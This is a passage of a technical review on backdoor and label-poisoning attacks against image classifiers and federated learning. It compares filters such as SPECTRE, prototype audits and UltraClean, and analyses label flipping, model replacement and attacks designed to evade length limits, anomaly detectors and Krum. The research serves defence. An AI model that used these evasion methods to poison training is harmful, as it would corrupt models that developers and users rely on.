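| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

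SPECTRE's result on trucks is close to the published one, a success rate of 1.7% with 91.47% clean accuracy, so Dey and Islam seem to have compared their audit with a properly built copy. Their earlier copy had an error that anyone comparing filters could easily make. It applied one cutoff across all classes, although SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class. On dogs, this found 23.3% of the false labels, while deleting the same number of examples within the right class would have found 80.5%.

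At least 8,500 of the 10,000 pictures that SPECTRE deleted had correct labels, since there were only 1,500 false ones. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two older defences that search the same kind of features, were about as wasteful on trucks. SPECTRE deletes far fewer clean pictures if it is given the target class. On dogs, it could then find 82.8% of the false labels while deleting 1,739 clean pictures, which is roughly as good as the prototype audit, but a developer wouldn't normally know the class.

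The audit is also faster. Including the final training run, it takes about 8% longer than training the model once, and most of the extra time is spent running DINOv2 on every picture. SPECTRE takes twice as long as a single training run because the developer must first train a network on the poisoned data.

### Class pairs on which the attack survives

The prototype audit stopped the truck-to-deer attack but not the others that Dey and Islam tried. On three harder pairs, the model still assigned the attacker's class to about a quarter of triggered pictures: 24.6% for cars as trucks, 24.4% for cats as dogs and 24.3% for dogs as cats. The last figure includes some ordinary confusion between dogs and cats.

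Dey and Islam looked for a way to tell in advance which pairs of classes an audit can protect. For each ordered pair, they counted the pictures that an attacker could relabel without most of the 20 neighbours disagreeing. The count was zero for trucks relabelled as deer. For three harder pairs, it was 72, 82 and 265, yet almost the same share of the attack survived on each. The count may therefore separate safe pairs from unsafe ones, but it doesn't predict how unsafe a pair is. Even the evidence for the separation is limited, because 29 of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs have a count of zero and they tested the attack on only one of them.

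### When a better detection score gives a worse model

Dey and Islam also had several tests delete the same number of pictures and compared the retrained models. These are the results for dogs relabelled as cats:

| Test on DINOv2 features | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
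| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Prototype, trimmed averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

Confident learning has a higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype test, but attack success after cleaning is 2.6 times as high. AUROC measures the whole ranking, and most of the 48,500 correct labels are easy to rank below the false ones. A developer deletes only the top few thousand pictures, so ranking errors among those matter much more.

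Dey and Islam conclude that detection quality doesn't predict protection, but their figures count much more strongly against relying on AUROC than against detection scores in general. AUPRC correctly ranked both prototype tests well above the others, and the remaining reversals in its ranking are small. The two prototype tests differ by 2.7 points, while repeated training runs with the trimmed version had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Retraining the model is still the safer way to compare filters, and it takes about an hour on this dataset.

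### An attacker who knows the audit

The ranking of the tests changed when Dey and Islam gave the attacker the developer's encoder and scoring code. The attacker then chose only false labels that the prototype audit would score as ordinary. When dogs were relabelled as cats, that audit found 1.4% of the chosen labels, while the coarser neighbour test found 58.5%. The neighbour test was also harder to evade directly. At the same level of stealth, the attacker could place 579 false labels below the prototype audit's cutoff but only 5 below the neighbour test's.

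Switching to the test that the attacker hadn't prepared for made little difference to the retrained models. When the attacker chose labels to evade the prototype audit, the attack succeeded 24.17% of the time if the developer used that audit and 22.20% if the developer used the neighbour test. Three training runs are too few to establish a difference that small. The neighbour test caught 45.0% of the false labels and the prototype audit caught 28.4%, so catching more of them gave almost no extra protection.

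An attacker who has to avoid the audit apparently gives up most of the backdoor's strength. Deletion lowered the success of the evasive attacks by only 4 or 5 points, so they would have succeeded less than 30% of the time with no defence. The ordinary attack on the same pair succeeded 94.67% of the time.

A more capable attacker might lose less to the audit. The one in this test chose which pictures to relabel but didn't redesign the rest of the attack around the audit. Dey and Islam also tested only CIFAR-10, one network, one working trigger and one number of false labels. DINOv2 suits that dataset unusually well, since a simple neighbour vote on its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly. The audit depends on pictures forming neat groups in those features, and medical scans or satellite pictures may not group as neatly.

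### Clean-label poison has no wrong label to find

A perfect label audit would pass a stamped picture of a deer labelled "deer". It might flag some clean-label poison by accident, because attackers often choose or create pictures that are hard to recognise, which can lie far from the rest of their class. A reviewer would then find the label correct and put the picture back.

The remaining tests look for the trigger, and they usually need a network that has learned it. Dey and Islam found a clear example with activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups without checking whether the labels are right. Within the target class of their dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's, which is far worse than guessing. DINOv2 had never learned the trigger, so there was no reason for its features to group the poisoned pictures together.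 A developer worried about both false labels and altered inputs may therefore need both kinds of features.

Searching a poisoned network's features doesn't reliably find the poison either. Li and colleagues tried to isolate poison with activation clustering and spectral signatures. Both methods did well on two dirty-label attacks but poorly on four other attacks, including the stripes and the label-consistent attack. The researchers suggest that triggers covering the whole picture leave a less distinct trace.

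Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, test the input more directly. They train a network on the suspect data and then smooth each picture in two different ways. If $v$ is the network's list of class probabilities for the original picture, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the lists for the smoothed copies, the suspicion score is

$$s=\|v-v_1\|_1+\|v-v_2\|_1$$

Smoothing damages many triggers, so the network's output should change more for a poisoned picture than for an ordinary one. The developer scores each picture by the size of this change, without using its label, then deletes the highest-scoring share of the training set and retrains.

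| Clean-label attack | Share of training set deleted | Poison caught | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, traffic signs | None | – | 51.53% |
| | 10% | 9.45% | 40.08% |
| | 30% | 39.86% | 1.91% |
| Label-consistent, CIFAR-10 | None | – | 99.98% |
| | 10% | 88.80% | 74.95% |
| | 20% | 94.65% | 52.94% |
| | 30% | 97.40% | 1.59% |
| Hidden-trigger, ImageNet | None | – | 48.00% |
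| | 1% | 57.25% | 9.20% |
| | 4% | 83.50% | 0.00% |

The hidden-trigger result is the strongest, because only 400 poisoned pictures were hidden among more than a million, and spectral signatures had found none of the poison for eight of ten target classes in separate tests. However, removing 334 of the poisoned pictures meant deleting 4% of ImageNet, which is over 40,000 pictures.

For the stripes, the score was little better at finding poison than random deletion, which would catch about 10% of the poison if 10% of the pictures were deleted and about 30% if 30% were. The attack still failed when the score was used to delete 30% of the pictures, perhaps because it was already weak and needed all of its poison. Clean accuracy also fell, from 95.49% to 88.54%.

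The label-consistent result also needs caution, because the poison in that test had a distortion limit of 1,200. Turner and colleagues had stopped at 300 on the same scale to keep the labels believable. Poison made with the lower limit would be more likely to pass a human reviewer, and it was also harder for the filter to find. When Zhao and Lao used a limit of 300 and searched only the target class, they caught 75.55% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded 25.50% of the time after retraining.

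Developers can also repair a trained model or alter the pictures it receives. Huang and colleagues tried both on the label-consistent attack with the smaller distortion. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, reduced the attack's success rate from 99.33% to 1.31% without lowering clean accuracy. That is a better trade-off than DBD's, which reduced the success rate to 0.01% but lowered clean accuracy by five points. However, Neural Cleanse requires a small set of trusted pictures. It also had almost no effect on *WaNet*, a dirty-label attack that bends the picture, so it may do badly against clean-label triggers that aren't small patches. Shrinking each incoming picture slightly and padding the edges requires no trusted data. It reduced the success rate to 9.60% but lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

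The checkerboard attack is harder for most of these methods to stop because it can work with 20 poisoned pictures. Yang and colleagues tested it against 19 defences and report that none consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy, though a defence may still have worked on some datasets. Filters that start by setting aside 1% of CIFAR-10 as suspected poison would remove 500 pictures, at least 480 of them clean.

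## Federated learning simulations of label flipping and update poisoning

The filters in the previous section work only on examples the developer can see. In federated learning, participants keep their data private, so the server can't check whether a label matches its input. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard phone keyboard this way. An attacker who joins such a system controls the labels on their own data. How much harm they can do depends on whether they can alter only that data or also the model update they send to the server.

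### How a server combines updates

In each round, the server sends the current model, with parameters $\theta$, to $k$ participants, called clients. Client $i$ trains it on private data, ends up with parameters $\theta_i$, and sends back the difference, $u_i=\theta_i-\theta$, which is its update. The server adds the average update to the model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i$$

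This is federated averaging. Some systems give more weight to clients with more data, but equal weights are enough for the arguments here.

The clean-label restriction assumes that somebody rejects wrong labels. Nobody can do this on phones, so Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, conclude that clean-label poisoning isn't relevant when the clients are personal devices. It could still matter in a federation of hospitals or banks, where each organisation can inspect the records its patients or customers supply. It could also matter if an outsider sends messages to honest phone users, because the outsider then controls some of the inputs but not the labels. The simulations below cover neither case, because the attacker controls whole clients.

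A label-flipping client trains exactly as the server asks, but on false labels. *FLAegis* (2025) notes that this requires control of the labels but not of the training process. An update-poisoning client can send any numbers as its update, which usually requires breaking into the software on the device. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $\max(x,y)$. Its slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a slope of 50, but a crafted update can contain that number.

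### Label flipping by up to half the clients

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST evenly and at random among 50 clients. Five clients took part in each of 200 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled all their images of one class, the source class, as another and then trained normally. The table shows how many percentage points the model's accuracy on the source class fell.

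| Malicious clients | Dogs labelled "cat" | Shirts labelled "T-shirt" | Trousers labelled "dress" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 40.3 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 39 | 45.4 |

When 40% of the clients were malicious, the model classified no dogs correctly, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Misclassifying every dog should have lowered accuracy by about seven points. The drop was about three points smaller, presumably because the model labelled more images "cat" and so classified more of the real cats correctly. A server that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

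Federated training protected the model no better than ordinary training. With 10% of clients malicious, about 500 dog pictures carried false labels, and the model lost 7.9 points, close to the estimate for 500 random flips in Jha and colleagues' centrally held data. With 30% malicious, or about 1,500 false labels, the loss was roughly twice theirs. The classes and networks differ, so federation may not have caused the larger loss.

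The attack's effect depended heavily on its timing. When the attackers stopped at round 75, the model recovered and was usually as good in the end as one trained without them. Attacks that began at round 75 could still affect the finished model, although the damage faded quickly whenever fewer malicious clients took part. With 10% of clients malicious, the final model recognised 57.5% of dogs if at least one attacker joined the last round and 73.1% if none did. A random group of five clients would include at least one of the five attackers about 42% of the time. A server might reduce this risk by averaging models from the last several rounds, but Tolpegin and colleagues didn't test that.

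*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern across eight types of model. Label flipping in the middle of training had little effect, while flipping at the end or throughout did more harm.

Attackers can also improve their chances of joining the last rounds. Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so an attacker could keep phones plugged in during the day, when most honest users are carrying theirs. In simulations where malicious clients made up at least 10% of all clients and the server selected them more often than honest ones, losses on the source class could exceed 20 points.

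### One client among a hundred

Suppose 100 clients take part in a round with equal weight. The current model $G$ has almost finished training, so the 99 honest updates roughly cancel out. The remaining client has trained a model $X$ with a backdoor. If it sends the step from $G$ to $X$, the server divides that step by 100 and the model moves only 1% of the way to $X$. The server also divides the update by 100 if the client instead trains honestly on flipped labels.

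A client that can edit its update can multiply it by 100 first:

$$G+\frac{1}{100}\cdot 100\,(X-G)=X$$

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) use the term "model replacement" for an attack in which the attacker's model replaces everyone else's. It works best late in training, when the honest updates cancel out. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives a version for unequal weights, in which a client with less weight must scale its update by a proportionally larger factor.

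The 1% figure understates what a label flipper can do late in training. By then the honest updates nearly cancel out, so the label flipper's small share may account for most of the remaining change in the model. This could explain why late attacks took effect so quickly in Tolpegin and colleagues' tests.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall. The images already contained these triggers, so poisoning a client's data took little more than false labels. A single scaled update raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, after which it slowly declined. Data poisoning by one client in one round failed. Over many rounds, scaled updates from 1% of the clients worked as well as poisoned data from 20%.

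For each trigger, the researchers tested altered copies of just three held-out pictures, so these success rates are weak evidence about green cars in general. They also tried the *BadNets* patch, which works on any picture. Model replacement planted that backdoor too, while after data poisoning the model classified 10% of the stamped pictures as birds. Birds make up 10% of the dataset, so the attack success rate, which excludes real birds, was probably close to zero.

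The advantage was larger for next-word prediction with about 80,000 clients, but the paper gives two different figures for it. According to the introduction, eight clients sending crafted updates achieved as much as 400 with poisoned data. The results section gives 0.01% and 2.5% of clients, which would be about eight and 2,000.

Scaling doesn't always help this much. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) multiplied updates by 5 and 10 and found only slightly higher attack success, along with lower accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than sending smaller backdoored updates over many rounds. It adds that a backdoor from a single client may gradually fade.

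### A limit on the length of updates

A server can counter scaling by shortening any update longer than a chosen limit $\tau$:

$$u\;\rightarrow\;u\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|u\|}\right)$$

The table applies this to the example with 100 clients and shows how far one client moves the model, on a scale where 1 is full replacement.

| What the client sends | Length | No limit | Limit of 1 | Limit of 3 |
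|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from flipped labels | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Crafted update scaled by 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

If the server limits each update to the length of an ordinary one, an attacker gains nothing by scaling up a crafted update. A looser limit leaves the attacker some advantage, but the server may need one if honest clients with unusual data send long updates. The server must also be able to measure each update. Some systems use secure aggregation, which protects privacy by revealing only the combined update, so they would need another way to enforce the limit.

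A limit on length still leaves the attacker free to choose the direction. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed an attack that trains the model to do worse on ordinary data and then shrinks the resulting update to an acceptable length. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the malicious model with the loss

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term rewards accuracy on both ordinary and backdoored inputs, and the second penalises anything the server's detector would flag as unusual. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) also notes that attackers can adapt model replacement to get past checks on the length and variance of updates.

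Fang and others published a well-known attack in 2020 that aims to make the model worse at everything. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe the version that targets Krum, a server rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The attackers estimate whether each parameter is rising or falling, written as $s=+1$ or $-1$, and submit

$$w=w_{\text{global}}-\lambda s$$

which pushes every parameter the wrong way. They then search for a value of $\lambda$ at which Krum will still choose their update. If it does, the update replaces the average altogether, and no honest clients are left to dilute it.

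### Accuracy and backdoors rank the attacks differently

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against the same 17 defences. All clients took part in every round, and the tests covered two training methods with even and uneven data. The table shows CIFAR-10 averages over all these conditions. "Success" is the share of attacked test inputs that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Clean accuracy | Success |
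|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.2% | – |
| Label flipping | Labels | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| *BadNets* patch | Pictures and labels | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| Model replacement | Data and update | 63.4% | 57.3% |
| Attack by Fang and others | Update | 50.5% | – |
| Random noise | Update | 50.3% | – |

Crafted updates lowered overall accuracy far more than label flipping did. The attack by Fang and others reduced it by about 21 points, compared with about one point for label flipping. Sending random noise did just as much damage, so a sophisticated method wasn't necessary. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* found a similar contrast. Without outlier detection, crafted updates reduced three of the six types of network it tested to essentially random answers.

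The ranking changed for backdoor attacks. Clients that stamped and relabelled pictures and then trained honestly did better on average than those that used model replacement, and they did less damage to clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute model replacement's weaker results to settings that need adjusting for each dataset and training method. The poisoned clients also joined every round, so they could renew the backdoor each time. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, the same patch failed with data poisoning alone, but each client joined only about one round in ten.

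*XFED* (2026) describes data poisoning as only minimally effective at lowering the model's accuracy, and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) relays an argument that averaging can dilute dirty-label poison until it is largely ineffective. The benchmark supports these claims for overall accuracy but not for backdoors. Tolpegin and colleagues' model also misclassified every dog image, even though its overall accuracy fell by only four points.

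The defences also rank differently depending on the attacker's goal. The table shows averages on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for eight attacks on overall accuracy and seven aimed at a class or trigger. Higher numbers are better in the first column and lower ones in the second.

| Server's rule | Accuracy under attacks on accuracy | Success of attacks on a class or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 76.7% |
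| Limit on update length | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| Median of each parameter | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

The length limit helped considerably against attacks on accuracy but barely helped against the others. That fits the worked example, since clients that train honestly on poisoned data don't rely on unusually long updates. Krum did worse than a plain average against attacks on accuracy, perhaps partly because Fang and others had designed their attack so that Krum would pick the malicious update.

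FLTrust did best on both measures. The server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. Somebody has to collect and label that dataset, so the method brings back the need for trusted labels.

### Attacks on a system with a billion phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most simulations give the attacker far too many clients. Earlier work on lowering overall accuracy typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for an attacker who only poisons data and 0.01% for one who sends crafted updates. The second limit is lower because breaking into phones and staying undetected is harder than poisoning data.

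They simulated such shares with a plain average as the server's rule. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | Clients | Accuracy without attack | Flipped labels on 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

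Crafted updates did more damage than flipped labels on all three datasets, with a tenth as many malicious clients. However, the paper later gives the losses on FEMNIST as about 5 points for flipped labels and 2 for crafted updates, which reverses the order for that dataset.

When the server limited update length or used one of two more complex rules, no attack at these shares lowered accuracy by more than about one point. Label flipping also depended on implausibly large datasets. Each malicious CIFAR-10 client trained on 50,000 poisoned examples, while the average honest client had 50. When at most 1% of clients were malicious, label flipping had a negligible effect on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST even when the server capped each client's dataset as high as 1,000 times the honest average.

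Much of this robustness comes from how the server selects clients. If it picks 50 clients at random in each of 500 rounds and 0.01% are malicious, it will pick a malicious client only two or three times. In Tolpegin and colleagues' standard test, the server would pick malicious clients about 100 times over 200 rounds.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also measured damage in a way that favours the server. They recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so an update that ruined the model near the end might barely affect the result. That is reasonable if the server keeps earlier versions and can tell which was best, but too optimistic if it releases the model from the last round.

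Judging risk by the percentage of malicious clients can also make a small federation look safer than it is. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25. Before running costs, an attacker would spend $2.5 million on phones to match 0.01% of a billion clients, but only $85,000 to match 10% of 34,000 clients. The researchers assume that the operator can keep out fake clients, which may be harder for a small company than for Google.

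Shejwalkar and colleagues also left out backdoors, studying only attacks on overall accuracy. They note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even where it doesn't affect overall accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, crafted updates planted a backdoor with 0.01% of the clients, which is within the realistic range. Data poisoning needed 0.5% or 2.5%, depending on which of their figures is right, and both are above the realistic limit of 0.1%. But the server in that test didn't limit update length, so the test doesn't show whether 0.01% of clients could plant a backdoor on a server that did.

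### Honest clients that resemble label flippers

Tolpegin and colleagues also proposed a way to detect clients that flip labels by examining their updates. The server takes only the parameters that feed the output for the suspected source class, such as "dog", and reduces them to two dimensions. Updates from malicious and honest clients formed separate clusters even when only 2% of clients were malicious. But every client in that test had a random sample of the same data, which real clients don't have. One phone may hold hundreds of pictures of cats and none of dogs.

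The cat owner's honest update can look much like an attack. For a picture labelled "cat", a training step lowers the model's score for "dog" in proportion to the probability $p_{\text{dog}}$ that the model currently gives to "dog". Suppose that this probability is 0.15 for an average picture of a cat and 0.8 for an average picture of a dog. Consider only the constant that the model adds to every picture's dog score:

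| Client | Pictures labelled "cat" | Average $p_{\text{dog}}$ | Total downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cat owner | 800 cats | 0.15 | 120 |
| Label flipper | 150 dogs | 0.8 | 120 |

Both clients' updates lower this constant by the same amount. The updates differ in the other parameters, because the cat owner's update depends on features of cats and the label flipper's on features of dogs. But cats and dogs share many features, so distinguishing the clients may be hard for a server that receives only the updates.

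A server that removes unusual updates may therefore discard updates from honest clients. If only one hospital in a federation treats a rare disease, its update will probably stand out. If the server discards that update, the model may never learn to recognise the disease. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that federated learning exists largely to use such varied data, so the server has to accept updates that differ greatly from the current model.

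FoolsGold, a defence in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar, because attackers with a common goal tend to behave alike. This can work when honest clients have varied data, but if their data are similar, their updates will be too, and FoolsGold may give them less weight as well.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that a plain average can be the better choice when data are very uneven and attackers only change labels. Let $\nabla f$ be the average gradient of the honest clients. Suppose that a share $\delta$ of clients have false labels and that none of their gradients lies farther than $A$ from $\nabla f$. The average over all clients then satisfies

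$$\|\text{average gradient}-\nabla f\|\;\le\;\delta A$$

With 10% of clients poisoned, the plain average's error is at most a tenth of $A$, however much the honest clients differ. Rules designed to resist crafted updates can make larger errors as honest clients' data become more varied, because they may discard or shrink honest contributions. Peng and colleagues prove that the plain average has a better guarantee once the data are uneven enough, and report that their experiments support this. LFighter, a defence built to find label flippers by clustering gradients, also did worse on very uneven data.

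The guarantee holds only if the attackers follow the training procedure. False labels can distort a gradient only so much, but a crafted update can be as long as the attacker likes, so there is no finite $A$. A server that uses a plain average to avoid excluding unusual clients therefore still needs a limit on update length. Even with a limit, uneven data remain a weak point. Across Zhang and colleagues' tests of attacks on overall accuracy with uneven data, only FLTrust kept average accuracy at about 80%, compared with about 66% for the length limit. Some of that loss came from the uneven data alone, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.7% to 63.0% with one of the two training methods.
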